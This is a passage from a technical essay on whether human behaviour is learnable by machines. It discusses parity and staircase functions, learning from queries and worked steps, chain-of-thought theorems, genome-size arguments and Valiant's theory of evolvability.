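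The class of compositionally sparse functions therefore includes pseudorandom functions, so no efficient learner can learn every function in it if one-way functions exist. Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge this. In their view, compositional sparsity explains why deep networks can *represent* the functions we care about, but learning them requires further structure or more information than inputs and outputs. They leave open which hierarchies a learner can discover from data.

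Poggio (2025) is less cautious. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, a short paper that lists the language model GPT-5 as co-author, claims that compositional sparsity leads to "efficient optimization as well", because a search can proceed level by level. If this claim were about learning from inputs and outputs alone, it would contradict the hardness theorem that Danhofer and colleagues cite. The paper's theorem about learning is weaker than the claim, because it assumes training data that include the results of the intermediate steps.

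Compositional sparsity therefore can't settle whether human behaviour is learnable. If human thinking is an efficient computation, it is compositionally sparse, but so are pseudorandom functions. Van Rooij and colleagues could accept that human thinking is compositionally sparse without giving up any part of their argument.

### Parity

*Parity* is whether the number of "yes" inputs is odd. It has a very simple hierarchical structure, since one can compute it by taking the parity of each pair of inputs, then of each pair of results, and so on up a binary tree. However, ReLU networks struggle to learn it.

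Suppose a learner knows that the target is the parity of three out of 100 yes/no inputs, but not which three. There are 161,700 possible sets, so a computer can try them all. If the target is the parity of ten inputs, there are about 1.7 × 10^13 sets, which would take several hours at a billion sets a second. For the parity of 30 inputs, the search would take about 900 million years. The learner needs few examples, though. The parity of a wrong set matches the target on a random example half the time, so 51 examples are enough to identify the correct set of ten with 99% confidence.

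The search is hard because a nearly correct answer scores no better than a random one. Suppose a learner has found nine of the ten inputs and has one wrong. Its parity differs from the target's whenever the input it missed and the one it chose instead have different values. With random inputs this happens half the time, so the learner scores 50%, the same as if it had all ten wrong.

Gradient descent depends on small improvements, so this is a serious problem for it. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, estimate how strongly the first training steps point towards the right inputs. For a parity of k out of d inputs, this signal is of order d^(−(k−1)/2). When d is 100, that is about 0.01 for a parity of three inputs and 10^(−9) for a parity of ten. An average over N random examples fluctuates by about 1/√N, so detecting the signal takes roughly 10^4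 examples for three inputs and 10^18 for ten.

Gaussian elimination avoids the search, as it did for Hirahara's instances. With 110 random examples, the equations have a single solution with probability above 99.9%, and a computer finds it in about a million elementary steps, whether the set has three members or thirty.

But this method works only if every answer is correct. If 10% of the answers are wrong, 100 randomly chosen equations are all correct only about once in 38,000 attempts, and the chance shrinks exponentially as the number of inputs grows. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for learning parities from noisy answers, and some ciphers rely on this difficulty.

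### Targets that a learner can pick up in stages

A small change to the target makes the hidden parity easy for gradient descent. We write +1 for "no" and −1 for "yes", so that the parity of several inputs is their product. Suppose the hidden inputs are a, b and c. Instead of the product abc alone, the target is now the sum

a + ab + abc.

The average value of this sum is 1 when a is +1 and −1 when a is −1, and no other input affects the average by itself. A learner can therefore find a by examining the 100 inputs one at a time. It can then subtract a and look only at cases where a is +1, which leaves b + bc. It can find b in the same way, and then c. For a similar sum with ten hidden inputs, the learner examines 100 + 99 + ... + 91 = 955 candidates, whereas a learner searching for the ten-input product alone would have to consider 1.7 × 10^13 sets.

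In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) named such targets *staircases* and defined them as targets in which every term with two or more inputs contains another term with exactly one fewer input. They proved that a certain kind of network, trained one layer at a time on uniformly random inputs, learns staircases in polynomial time if the number of terms is moderate and none of them is too weak or too strong. In their experiments, a more standard five-layer network with 30 inputs made no progress when the target was the product of ten of its inputs. With the same settings, it learned the ten-step staircase almost perfectly, picking up the terms in order of length.

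The 2023 paper extends this to staircases with missing steps. The *leap* of a target is the largest number of new inputs that a learner has to find at once if it takes the terms in the best possible order. The sum a + abcde has a leap of four, because after a the learner has to find b, c, d and e together. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary network needs on the order of d^(leap − 1) training steps, and at least on the order of d, if each step uses a fresh example. For 100 inputs this gives the following estimates, without constant factors:

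| Target | Leap | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Product of ten inputs | 10 | 10^18 |
| The same, plus the product of five of them | 5 | 10^8 |
| Full staircase up to ten inputs | 1 | 100 |

A single intermediate term therefore saves a factor of ten billion. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks trained with a modified procedure on certain targets, with inputs drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. They also trained a network on a target whose terms had 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs. The network's error stayed level for a long time, dropped suddenly when the network found the next group of inputs, and then stayed level again.

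Something similar happens with pictures. *Chain-of-Sketch* (2024) reports that a network trained to draw a sketch of the solution to a visual puzzle learned the sketch in stages, easier parts first. But we can't apply the formulas directly to such cases, because the theory assumes that inputs are independent of one another, and pixels and words are not. Danhofer and colleagues also warn that seemingly minor assumptions, such as using each example only once, can completely change how many examples a learner needs.

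### The same structure and different learners

Whether a structure makes learning easier depends on the learner. A long parity with noiseless answers is easy for Gaussian elimination but practically impossible for an ordinary network. A staircase is easy for the network but hard for some older methods, which compute a fixed list of features from the input and learn only how much weight to give each one. According to *Sliding down the stairs* (2024), such a method needs on the order of d^k examples for a target that depends on k out of d inputs, even if the target is a staircase, whereas a two-layer network needs on the order of d. If the target depends on ten out of 100 inputs, this is roughly 10^20 examples versus 100. Because the features can't change in response to what the method has already learned, it can't use one step of the staircase to reach the next.

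The 2021 paper on staircases also describes a target that may have to be learned from its longest term to its shortest. Suppose the target contains the product of all 100 inputs, the product of some 99 of them, the product of some 98 of those, and so on, down to a product of 50. A learner designed for such targets can start with the longest term, because there is only one product of all 100 inputs. To find the next term, it tries leaving out each input in turn, which takes at most 100 attempts, and it repeats this until it reaches the last term. Gradient descent on an ordinary network starts with short terms, and here the shortest has 50 inputs. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent fails on such targets.

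The claim is limited to ordinary networks because other researchers have proved that gradient descent can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination, if the network is specially designed and the arithmetic is precise enough. However, someone must first build the algorithm into the network, which requires knowing what structure to expect.

Guerzhoy's objection therefore depends on human behaviour having the kind of structure that suits a learner somebody can build. If today's networks failed to learn human behaviour, that would not prove it is hard to learn, because another learner might use a structure that these networks miss.

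### Hierarchies that networks can learn

Hierarchy alone doesn't guarantee that a function can be learned, but two recent theorems identify conditions under which deep networks learn hierarchies. Both require the intermediate levels to be visible to the learner in some way.

In *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, Daniely (2026) studies data in which each example has many labels. A picture might have labels for dark regions, curved lines, leaves and trees. The simplest labels must be easy to compute from the input, and each of the others must be a simple function of simpler labels, such as one that depends on at most three of them. The learner doesn't know which labels are simple.

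Daniely proves that a *residual network*, in which each layer adds a correction to the output of the previous one, can learn all the labels in polynomial time if it is trained one layer at a time. The first layer learns the simplest labels. Further layers make these predictions more reliable, until the second-level labels are easy to compute from them. This repeats for each level, so the number of layers needed grows in proportion to the number of levels.

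According to Daniely, earlier proofs of this kind covered only targets that a shallow circuit can compute, whereas this one allows hierarchies of almost any depth. Even an arbitrary circuit of polynomial size becomes a learnable hierarchy if labels are supplied for its intermediate results. This doesn't contradict the hardness of learning pseudorandom functions, because the extra labels reveal information that the key would otherwise hide. Daniely accepts that such a target is probably intractable to learn from the final answers alone.

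Daniely thinks people unintentionally supply hierarchies of this kind. The internet contains a huge number of names and descriptions, from very simple to very complex, which may partly explain why large models succeed. This is plausible, but the theorem requires every training example to come with all of its correct labels, and Daniely points out that real examples usually have only one.

Ren, Dandi and Lee (2026) do without intermediate labels in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*. They study artificial data that resemble a language with a simple grammar. To produce an example, they start with its label and replace it with a short string of symbols according to randomly chosen rules. They then replace each symbol with another string, and so on for several levels. The learner sees only the final string and the label. Each symbol has several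 possible replacements, just as different phrases can express the same idea.

A learner can work backwards through these levels because, for any given label, strings that stand for the same symbol tend to occur equally often. It can group these strings, treat each group as one symbol, and repeat the process at the next level. Ren and colleagues prove that a deep convolutional network can efficiently learn such data under mild conditions. The proof requires that the labels provide a clear signal to each layer and that the relevant features are at least weakly identifiable.

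Parity lacks any such signal. If the label is the parity of the whole string, every short piece occurs equally often with both labels, so a learner can't tell which pieces belong together. A network can therefore learn some hierarchies and fail on others that look almost the same, depending on whether individual parts correlate with the label on their own.

### Regularities that researchers can measure in text

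We can check natural text for such connections. Language models learn to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word), and their predictions improve at a fairly regular rate as the amount of training text increases, a pattern called a *neural scaling law*. A model learning parity would instead make no progress for a long time and then improve suddenly.

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) try to predict the rate of improvement from two properties of the text. The first is how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens weakens as the distance n between them grows. They assume it falls as n^(−β). The second is how much knowing more of the preceding text helps predict the next token. Here n is the number of preceding tokens the reader already knows, and the uncertainty about the next token that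 looking further back could still remove falls as n^(−γ).

In a training text of P tokens, chance fluctuations are of order 1/√P. A connection is detectable only if it is stronger than this, which means that

n^(−β) > P^(−1/2), or equivalently n < P^(1/(2β)).

This is how far back a model can usefully look. If we put this distance into the second formula, the avoidable part of the prediction error should fall as P^(−γ/(2β)). If β were 1, a hundred times as much text would let a model look back ten times as far. The avoidable error would then fall by about half with γ = 0.325, the value Cagnetta and colleagues measured for a collection of simple children's stories.

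They compared the formula's predictions with the results of training two common types of language model from scratch on the stories and on Wikipedia articles. The predicted rates closely matched the observed ones over the range they tested, even though the formula has no adjustable numbers. This is good evidence that a network can learn these texts gradually, starting with short-range connections and then learning longer ones.

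The result again depends on the learner, because the derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use the text within its reach, so that most of its remaining error comes from not using text further back. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks and for methods that count how often each sequence of tokens occurs, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length.

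*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from Zipf's law: a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. Under explicit assumptions, this implies that the number of different words in a text grows as a power of its length. With a further assumption, the amount of information in the text also follows a power law, which leads to a neural scaling law. Why the information in natural language grows this way remains an open question.

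These measurements can't rule out that text also contains cryptographic regularities. Counting all possible contexts is infeasible, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the errors of trained networks. If part of a text depended on a secret key, no network would learn to predict that part, and it would look like real randomness in their data.

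## How explanations, questions and worked steps change what can be learned

The hardness results so far mostly concern a learner that receives random inputs with their final outputs, such as patients' answers with referral decisions, or encrypted shares with a hidden bit. People leave richer records. Textbooks show the steps of long division as well as the answers, programmers publish their code, and teachers write corrections on essays. Some functions that nobody can feasibly learn from final outputs alone become easy to learn from these records, although the theorems that show this make strong assumptions about who supplies them.

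### Asking questions

Suppose again that the target is the parity of ten hidden inputs out of 100. A learner that gets random examples and tries one set of inputs after another may have to try up to 1.7 × 10^13 sets. If it can choose the input values, it can set each input in turn to "yes", with all the others "no", and ask for the answer. The answer is "odd" exactly when the single "yes" is one of the hidden inputs, so 100 questions reveal all ten. A helpful teacher could reveal them too by giving those 100 cases as examples.

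In 1987, Dana Angluin published an algorithm that learns finite automata by asking questions. It can choose any string and ask whether the automaton accepts it. It can also propose a complete automaton and ask whether it is correct. If not, the teacher gives a string on which the proposal fails. Kearns and Valiant showed that no algorithm can efficiently learn finite automata from random examples alone unless breaking RSA or solving a related problem is easy.

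The learner works out the machine's states by comparing strings. Two strings must lead to different states if adding the same ending to both makes the machine accept one and reject the other. Suppose the machine reads the letters a and b, and accepts a string if the number of a's is a multiple of three. The learner first asks about short strings and finds that the machine accepts the empty string and b, but rejects a, aa and ab. It proposes a two-state machine that fits these answers by accepting only strings without an a. The teacher replies that the real machine also accepts aaa. In the proposed machine, a and aa lead to the same state, but adding another a to each gives aa, which the real machine rejects, and aaa, which it accepts. The learner therefore needs a third state. After a few more questions about where each state leads, its next proposal is correct.

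Every wrong proposal reveals at least one new state, so the learner needs at most 100 proposals for a machine with 100 states. The number of questions about single strings also grows only polynomially. Instead of having a teacher judge its proposals, the learner can test them on random examples. About 920 examples per proposal are enough for an error of at most 1% with 99% confidence. The learner still needs to choose which strings to ask about, because random data will rarely contain the same ending after the two beginnings it wants to compare.

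Even a learner that can choose its inputs can't learn pseudorandom functions. Angluin's algorithm also relies on a teacher who answers every question correctly and always about the same machine. Engineers can pay people to answer chosen questions, but two people may answer the same question differently, and one person may answer it differently on another day. Dr. Ingenia can't ask any questions, because AI-by-Learning gives her only samples.

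### Seeing the steps

The hidden parity is also easy to learn if the examples include worked steps. Suppose somebody goes through the ten hidden inputs in a fixed order and writes down the running parity after each. The learner sees all 100 inputs and the ten running parities, but not which inputs the person used. The running parity changes at a step exactly when that step's input is "yes", so the learner can find each step's input by comparing the changes with every remaining input and keeping the one that always matches. This takes at most 955 comparisons, as many as for the ten-step staircase. A wrong input matches a random example half the time, so 17 examples are enough to eliminate all the wrong ones with 99% confidence.

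This method can tolerate a few errors, unlike Gaussian elimination on final answers. Suppose the person gets a random 10% of the running parities wrong. At each step, the right input still matches at least 82% of the time, while a wrong one matches about 50%. By Chernoff's inequality, 224 examples are enough to distinguish the right input from the wrong ones at every step with 99% confidence.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, similarly proved that a simple neural network can learn any function that a program can compute efficiently, in polynomial time, if each training example includes the correct results of enough intermediate steps. During training, the network predicts each step from the correct results of the earlier ones, which is called *teacher forcing*. On new inputs it has to use its own earlier results,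 but the error rate of the final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the steps. If each of 100 steps goes wrong in 0.01% of cases, the final answer is wrong in at most 1%.

Malach (2023) showed in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* that even a predictor that only computes weighted sums of the preceding symbols can learn any efficiently computable function in this way. Malach concludes that if some program can realise AGI, simple predictors could in theory learn it, "given the appropriate data". This does not contradict the Ingenia Theorem, because the data in Malach's proof come from a predictor that already simulates the target program, and they record its internal computation. To get such data for human behaviour, somebody would have to record what the brain computes or already have a program that computes the same thing. Malach acknowledges that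 data with such long sequences of steps may be costly or even impossible to obtain.

Malach's predictors use a separate rule for each step, so the number of examples needed grows with the number of steps. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) instead studies predictors that apply the same rule at every step, as a language model does when it writes one token after another. A *chain of thought* is the sequence of intermediate tokens before the answer. The paper's most general example is the Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Its program is a table that specifies, for each internal state and each symbol on the tape, what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next.

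If the examples show all of this at every step, the learner only has to copy it into an empty table. A machine with 100 states and three tape symbols has 300 table entries. By the bound for finite classes, about 192,000 worked examples are enough for an error of 1% with 99% confidence, however many steps the machine runs, although longer runs take more time to read.

Joshi and colleagues also studied a simpler rule, which outputs 1 if a weighted sum of the last d bits reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. If the learner sees every step, linear programming finds suitable weights in polynomial time. If it sees only the final answers, no efficient learner succeeds in general, assuming that certain small circuits are hard to learn, which is true if RSA is secure. Even without the steps, on the order of d² examples contain enough information to learn the rule. *The Surprising Expressivity of a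 Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) therefore describes the main benefit of seeing the steps as computational.

These results support Guerzhoy's suggestion that the steps people write down with pen and paper may make learning easier. But the results hold only if the steps are complete and correct, and Joshi and colleagues' theory also assumes that a single fixed rule produced all of them.

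### Steps in the training of real networks

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can learn a parity in a single update if it receives the correct earlier steps of the calculation during training. The steps form a tree, starting with the parities of pairs of hidden inputs, then the parities of pairs of those results, and so on. If the network has to use its own earlier steps instead, it needs about one update per level of the tree, or five for 32 hidden inputs, and an extra check that blocks uninformative results. Training still compares each step with its correct value. If the network sees only final answers, small errors in the gradients can prevent it from learning for a very large number of updates.

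In experiments with 64 inputs, 32 of them hidden, and 100,000 examples, a network trained on final answers did no better than chance. Networks with teacher forcing or the extra check solved the problem. A network trained on the correct steps without either one failed because its errors built up. Kim and Suzuki made the task easier by building in a component that computes the parity of two inputs, so the network only had to learn which two results to combine at each step.

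Worked steps also help with ordinary arithmetic. Wies and colleagues cite an experiment by Nye and colleagues in which a language model added eight-digit numbers correctly over 99% of the time after training with the intermediate calculations, compared with about 35% without them. Malach trained a fairly simple network to write out every step when multiplying four-digit numbers, and it got 96.9% of new problems exactly right.

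### People who use different steps

Human records combine the methods of many people, which can make learning hard even if every step is correct. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) considers two people who always reach the same answer by different steps. Each example names the person who solved it, so the learner can study the two methods separately. However, the learner sees each method only on the problems that person solved, and its imitation of the method may fail on other problems. On a new problem, it has to decide which of its two imitations to trust.

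This decision can be infeasible if it is hard to predict who solves which problems. Joshi and colleagues proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that for the threshold rules no efficient learner can in general achieve any fixed level of accuracy above chance. Such a learner can still produce two answers, one of which is very likely right. The difficulty disappears if the learner can work out from the problem who would have solved it.

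A large, unsorted collection of solutions can also be too hard to learn from, even when a small set from one person would be enough. Joshi and colleagues describe an efficient learner that avoids both problems by choosing, as it goes, which solutions to request from each person. They connect their results with the work companies and researchers do to filter solutions and rewrite them in one style. For example, the NuminaMath-CoT data set contains solutions from school exercises, olympiads and online forums, all put into a uniform format.

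This is also a worst-case result. Nobody has shown that real people divide problems among their methods so unpredictably, and a problem's subject or wording may often reveal which method suits it.

### Rewards and the order of lessons

In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries to solve problems and receives a reward when it succeeds. For a yes/no question, knowing whether a guess was right reveals the answer, so if the problems are random, rewards make the hidden parity no easier to learn than final answers do. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also finds that feedback on the steps can remove a computational obstacle that remains with feedback on final answers alone.

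Rewards are more useful to a model that can already solve short problems. Suppose a model has to update a state once for each symbol it reads, like a finite automaton, and gets ten updates in a row right half the time. It will get a thousand updates right only about once in 10^30 attempts, because it has to succeed on 100 such stretches in a row. If it practises only on the full task, it will practically never receive a reward.

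Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues proved in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) that a *curriculum* avoids this difficulty. The learner starts with short problems and combines their solutions into longer ones. The starting model needs a reasonable chance of success only on the short problems, and a checker has to mark the learner's final states as correct or incorrect. The method works because each update depends only on the current state and the next symbol, so any stretch of a long problem is a complete short problem. The theorem assumes that such a starting model is available.

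Rajaraman and colleagues also studied a learner that can ask for the state after any step it chooses. Labelling every state of a T-step problem takes T requests. With a curriculum, the number of requests the learner needs grows more slowly than any power of T.

The evidence about large language models comes from experiments. Lightman and colleagues, cited by Kim and Suzuki, found that feedback on each step was significantly better than feedback on final answers for training models on difficult reasoning problems. Rajaraman and colleagues cite several studies in which a curriculum helped, but they say that when and why curricula help is poorly understood. According to Joshi and colleagues, reinforcement learning depends on abilities that models acquired earlier from text and worked solutions. Its success therefore doesn't show that rewards could replace the human data.

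### When some of the steps are missing

Human records seldom contain every step. Leaving out steps makes the hidden parity gradually harder to learn. For instance, if the examples show the running parity only after every fifth input, the learner has to find five inputs at once.

| When the examples show the running parity | Sets of inputs to try |
|---|---|
| After every hidden input | 955 |
| After every second one | 22,820 |
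| After every fifth one | 133 million |
| Only at the end | 17 trillion |

Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens a learner needs *length complexity*, and describes the same trade-off for parity in general. If each step combines up to k earlier values, the number of steps is inversely proportional to k, but the computing time for gradient-based methods grows exponentially with k.

For other functions, which steps are missing matters more than how many. The pseudorandom function described earlier starts from a secret key and produces 128 strings in turn, using one yes/no answer to choose each. If the examples show all of these strings, a learner that has seen one example starting with "no" and one starting with "yes" has both strings that can follow the key. It can then compute every value of the function from them without finding the key.

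Now suppose the examples show only the last 64 strings. The first of these helps only with inputs that begin with the same 65 answers, and the learner will almost certainly never see two such inputs. The function is therefore as hard to learn as before, even though the data includes half the steps.

Worked steps would also make the hard cases in the proof of the Ingenia Theorem easier to learn. Suppose each example from Hirahara's source included the decrypted shares of a smallest group of switches that satisfies the formula. Because the encryption is linear, each example would give at least one linear equation about each key. Gaussian elimination could then recover 1,000-bit keys from little more than 1,000 examples.

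However, much human thinking leaves no written trace. People recognise a friend's face or a sarcastic remark without being able to list any steps, and mathematicians seldom publish their failed attempts. A person's notes are like the symbols on a Turing machine's tape. To fill in the machine's transition table, the learner would also need the internal states, which the notes don't record.

People can also be wrong about why they did something. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice.

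An inaccurate report can still help a learner. If someone guesses an answer and then justifies it with a valid calculation, the learner can use the calculation to reach the same answer. But the shoppers' reasons couldn't have predicted their choices, because the stockings were identical. A learner would have to discover the effect of position from the choices, which is easy for such a simple regularity but may not be for others.

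Van Rooij and colleagues could argue that the steps missing from human records are the ones a learner needs most. The theorems about worked steps don't refute this, since they assume that no steps are missing. But the argument would need evidence about what the missing steps are like. A learner can fill them in by search if they resemble a few missing results in a parity, while no feasible learner can if they resemble the first 64 strings of the pseudorandom function. The Ingenia Theorem doesn't help decide which is the case, because its hard sources come without any steps. The general theory doesn't settle it either, since in 2025 Joshi and colleagues listed as an open question how many complete worked examples a learner needs if it has unlimited final answers.

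## Why human intelligence might have learnable structure

No theorem settles whether human behaviour has structure that makes it easier to learn, so any argument that it does has to rest on facts about people. Four seem relevant: the human genome is small, evolution produced human intelligence with limited resources, each generation learns its language and skills from the previous one, and individuals have short lives and limited brains.

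### A small genome and a large brain

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each has four possibilities and so takes two bits to record, which puts the whole genome at 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) compares the genome's capacity with the space needed to list every connection in the brain. He assumes about 10^11 neurons with a thousand connections each. Identifying the neuron at the far end of a connection takes 37 bits, so listing all 10^14 connections takes about 3.7 × 10^15 bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

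The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* is large enough to list the connections between its neurons. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for every pair of neurons takes about 91,000 bits. Its genome of roughly 100 million base pairs could store that table two thousand times over. The human genome is only about thirty times as large, which is too small to list the connections in a human brain, so it must contain rules for growing them. Such rules can be very short. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size.

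Whatever people are born with, including their way of learning, develops from the genome, which is only about 6.2 billion bits long. This suggests that the inborn part of human intelligence has a short description. By the Occam bound, about 430 billion examples are enough to learn a rule of that length with an error of 1%. An arbitrary function of just 100 yes/no inputs would take around 10^30 examples.

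Zador thinks the inborn part is large, at least in animals. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes. Pups raised by mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. He argues that selection favours inborn skills. Suppose two species perform equally well as adults, but one starts life at 98% of its adult performance while the other starts at 50% and has to learn for a month. More of the first species will survive to reproduce. Zador accepts that humans are an outlier, since they may spend more time learning than any other animal.

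*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024) tests whether a neural network's abilities can survive this sort of compression. The artificial genome is a small network that takes the labels of two neurons in a larger network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers train the large network, train the small one to reproduce its connection strengths, rebuild the large network from the small one's output, and repeat the cycle many times. They then test the rebuilt large network without further training.

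| Task | Compression | Accuracy when rebuilt | Accuracy after normal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the rebuilt connection strengths for the digits, accuracy fell to 10%, the level expected from guessing, so the small network had captured both how the connections were arranged and their typical sizes. At about 3,500-fold compression, the rebuilt network still played the video game BeamRider almost as well as the trained one.

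Compression also changed what some networks learned. A simulated cheetah that had to run forward often tumbled on its head or glided on its back instead. After 4.9-fold compression it ran normally, and it adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half. Compression gave the image networks a head start but did not otherwise speed up their learning. A network rebuilt for digits learned to classify clothing slightly more slowly than one that started with random connections.

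These compression factors are far below 600,000. The researchers also obtained the short descriptions with the help of gradient descent on the full-sized network, which can already learn these tasks. The experiments therefore show that good networks for some natural tasks have short descriptions, but they provide little evidence about how hard such descriptions are to find for tasks that nobody can yet learn. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that a similar method compressed networks for parity and for a simpler memory task without loss of performance. So a network can be highly compressible even if it computes a type of function that gradient descent often struggles to learn.

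### What the genome leaves out

DNA develops into a brain only with the help of a living cell. The amount of DNA needed to describe a brain therefore depends on the cell's machinery, just as the length of a program depends on the programming language. A description that a computer could use would have to include a program that simulates development as well as the DNA. *Complex computation from developmental priors* calls it a mystery how a genome unpacks into circuits for specific tasks, so nobody knows how long this program would be.

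The genome's 775 megabytes may greatly overstate what it contributes to the mind, because that figure includes the DNA for the rest of the body. Genome size is also a crude measure, since the marbled lungfish has more than forty times as much DNA as a human. Zador concludes that the human genome could have been much larger, and suggests that its small size may be an advantage because it favours general wiring rules over specific ones.

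The genome also leaves out everything that people learn. Rats are born with a tendency to form a mental map of their surroundings, for example, but each rat has to learn where things are. No gene determines whether a child will speak Japanese or Portuguese. Including what one person has learned may not make the description much longer. Someone who hears 150 words a minute for two hours a day will have heard about 130 million words by the age of twenty. At ten bits a word, a transcript would take 1.3 billion bits, about a fifth as many as the genome. A record of everything that person saw and did would take far more space, though much of it may have made no difference to their behaviour.

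But D covers everybody's behaviour, including people with thousands of languages and trades. A description of D has to include their cultures, which the size of the genome does not limit.

Even a complete description would limit only the number of examples. As with pseudorandom functions, its length would provide no evidence about computing time.

### Evolution as a form of learning

Evolution produced the human genome with limited resources. Zador speaks of quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. A blind search with 10^18 trials would typically find a particular string only if it were no longer than about 60 bits, and even 10^40 trials would raise that limit to only about 133 bits. So unless a surprisingly large share of all possible genomes leads to intelligence, evolution must have passed through intermediate stages that were useful in themselves.

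*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes evolution as a process that compresses the experience of an organism's ancestors into its genome, losing some detail on the way. Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, developed a precise theory of evolution as a form of learning. Imagine a cell that should make a certain protein under some conditions but not under others. Each of n conditions has the value +1 or −1, and an ideal function f gives the best response, also +1 or −1, to every combination x. If the cell's actual response is r(x), its performance is the average of

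f(x) × r(x)

over the combinations it meets. A performance of 1 means that the cell always responds correctly, and 0 means that it does no better than a coin toss.

In each generation, evolution can try a polynomial number of mutated versions of r, each on a polynomial number of experiences. If any perform noticeably better than r, one of them replaces it. Otherwise r stays the same or changes to a version that is about as good. A class of functions is *evolvable* if, for every f in the class, this process very probably reaches almost perfect performance from any starting point within a polynomial number of generations.

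Valiant proved that simple conjunctions are evolvable if all combinations of conditions are equally common. Suppose a protein is useful only when A, B and C are all present, and a cell starts by always making it. The cell is wrong 7/8 of the time. A mutation that makes production depend on an irrelevant condition, D, reduces the error rate to 1/2, because the cell now makes the protein less often. Requiring A as well reduces it to 1/4, replacing D with B reduces it to 1/8, and adding C removes the remaining errors.

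Parities are not evolvable, because every wrong parity scores the same. Gaussian elimination gets around this by combining individual examples, but natural selection responds only to total performance. Evolution is therefore a way of learning from *statistical queries*, a model that Kearns introduced. In this model, the learner has no access to individual examples and can query only approximate percentages, such as the share of patients who are over sixty and received a referral. According to *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010), Feldman proved that the evolvable classes are exactly those that can be learned by querying only how well various functions correlate with the target. The paper shows that this remains true if the target gradually changes.

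Whether a function is evolvable also depends on how the theory scores fitness. *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (2011) proves that conjunctions are not evolvable for every distribution under Valiant's original scoring rule. Under a different rule, threshold functions are evolvable for every distribution as long as no data points lie too close to the threshold.

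Every evolvable class is also efficiently learnable from random examples, so if human intelligence belonged to a broad evolvable class, it would be efficiently learnable too. But we know only that evolution reached one particular result, which doesn't show that it would have succeeded on a whole class of targets. Also, the examples in Valiant's theory show the most beneficial response to each situation, whereas D shows what people actually do.

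Valiant suggests that evolution as a whole is a series of stages, each with a target that the environment and the earlier stages have made evolvable. This resembles a staircase, in which each term a learner finds makes the next one easier to find. Zador's account of the last stage is consistent with this. The basic organisation of the neocortex existed about 100 million years ago, and modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago. He infers that language and reasoning may be fairly easy for an animal that already has a mouse's brain to achieve. However, a machine that learns from human records misses most of the stages, because those records come only from the last one.

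### Physicalism and P = NP

Guerzhoy's dilemma is that either P = NP or humans are an exponentially unlikely accident. It applies to skeptics who believe that people are purely physical (*physicalism*) but that no physical process can feasibly produce human-level language. Guerzhoy thinks that skeptics who simply assume P and NP differ may therefore be begging the question.

The dilemma leaves out some possibilities. Intractability describes how fast the work grows with a problem's size, and evolution on Earth is a single case of one size. A child can colour a small map with three colours even if no efficient method exists for maps in general. Similarly, evolution may have solved an easy or moderately sized case of an intractable problem, which would require neither a miracle nor P = NP. It also had a whole planet and hundreds of millions of years to work with. A process can be feasible on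 that scale and still be far beyond a company's resources, though Zador expects artificial evolution to be much faster than natural evolution.

Another difficulty is that people could only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved. Even if this happens on only one planet in 10^30, everyone who wonders about the origin of intelligence lives on such a planet. Their existence is therefore weak evidence that intelligence was likely to evolve. Guerzhoy mentions this *selection effect* as one way intelligence could have evolved despite being unlikely.

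However, the selection effect explains only what human existence depends on. People could presumably exist without web-building spiders or burrowing deer mice, yet evolution produced both. This suggests that complex inborn behaviour doesn't require an extraordinary accident. The evidence for language is weaker because, as far as anyone knows, human-level language evolved only once.

### How hard it is to evolve a mind

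Several theories in cognitive science assume that evolution has spared people from intractable reasoning. In one theory, evolution gave people a toolbox of quick rules of thumb, and in another, many specialised modules. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel, van Rooij and colleagues (2020) ask whether evolution could feasibly have done this.

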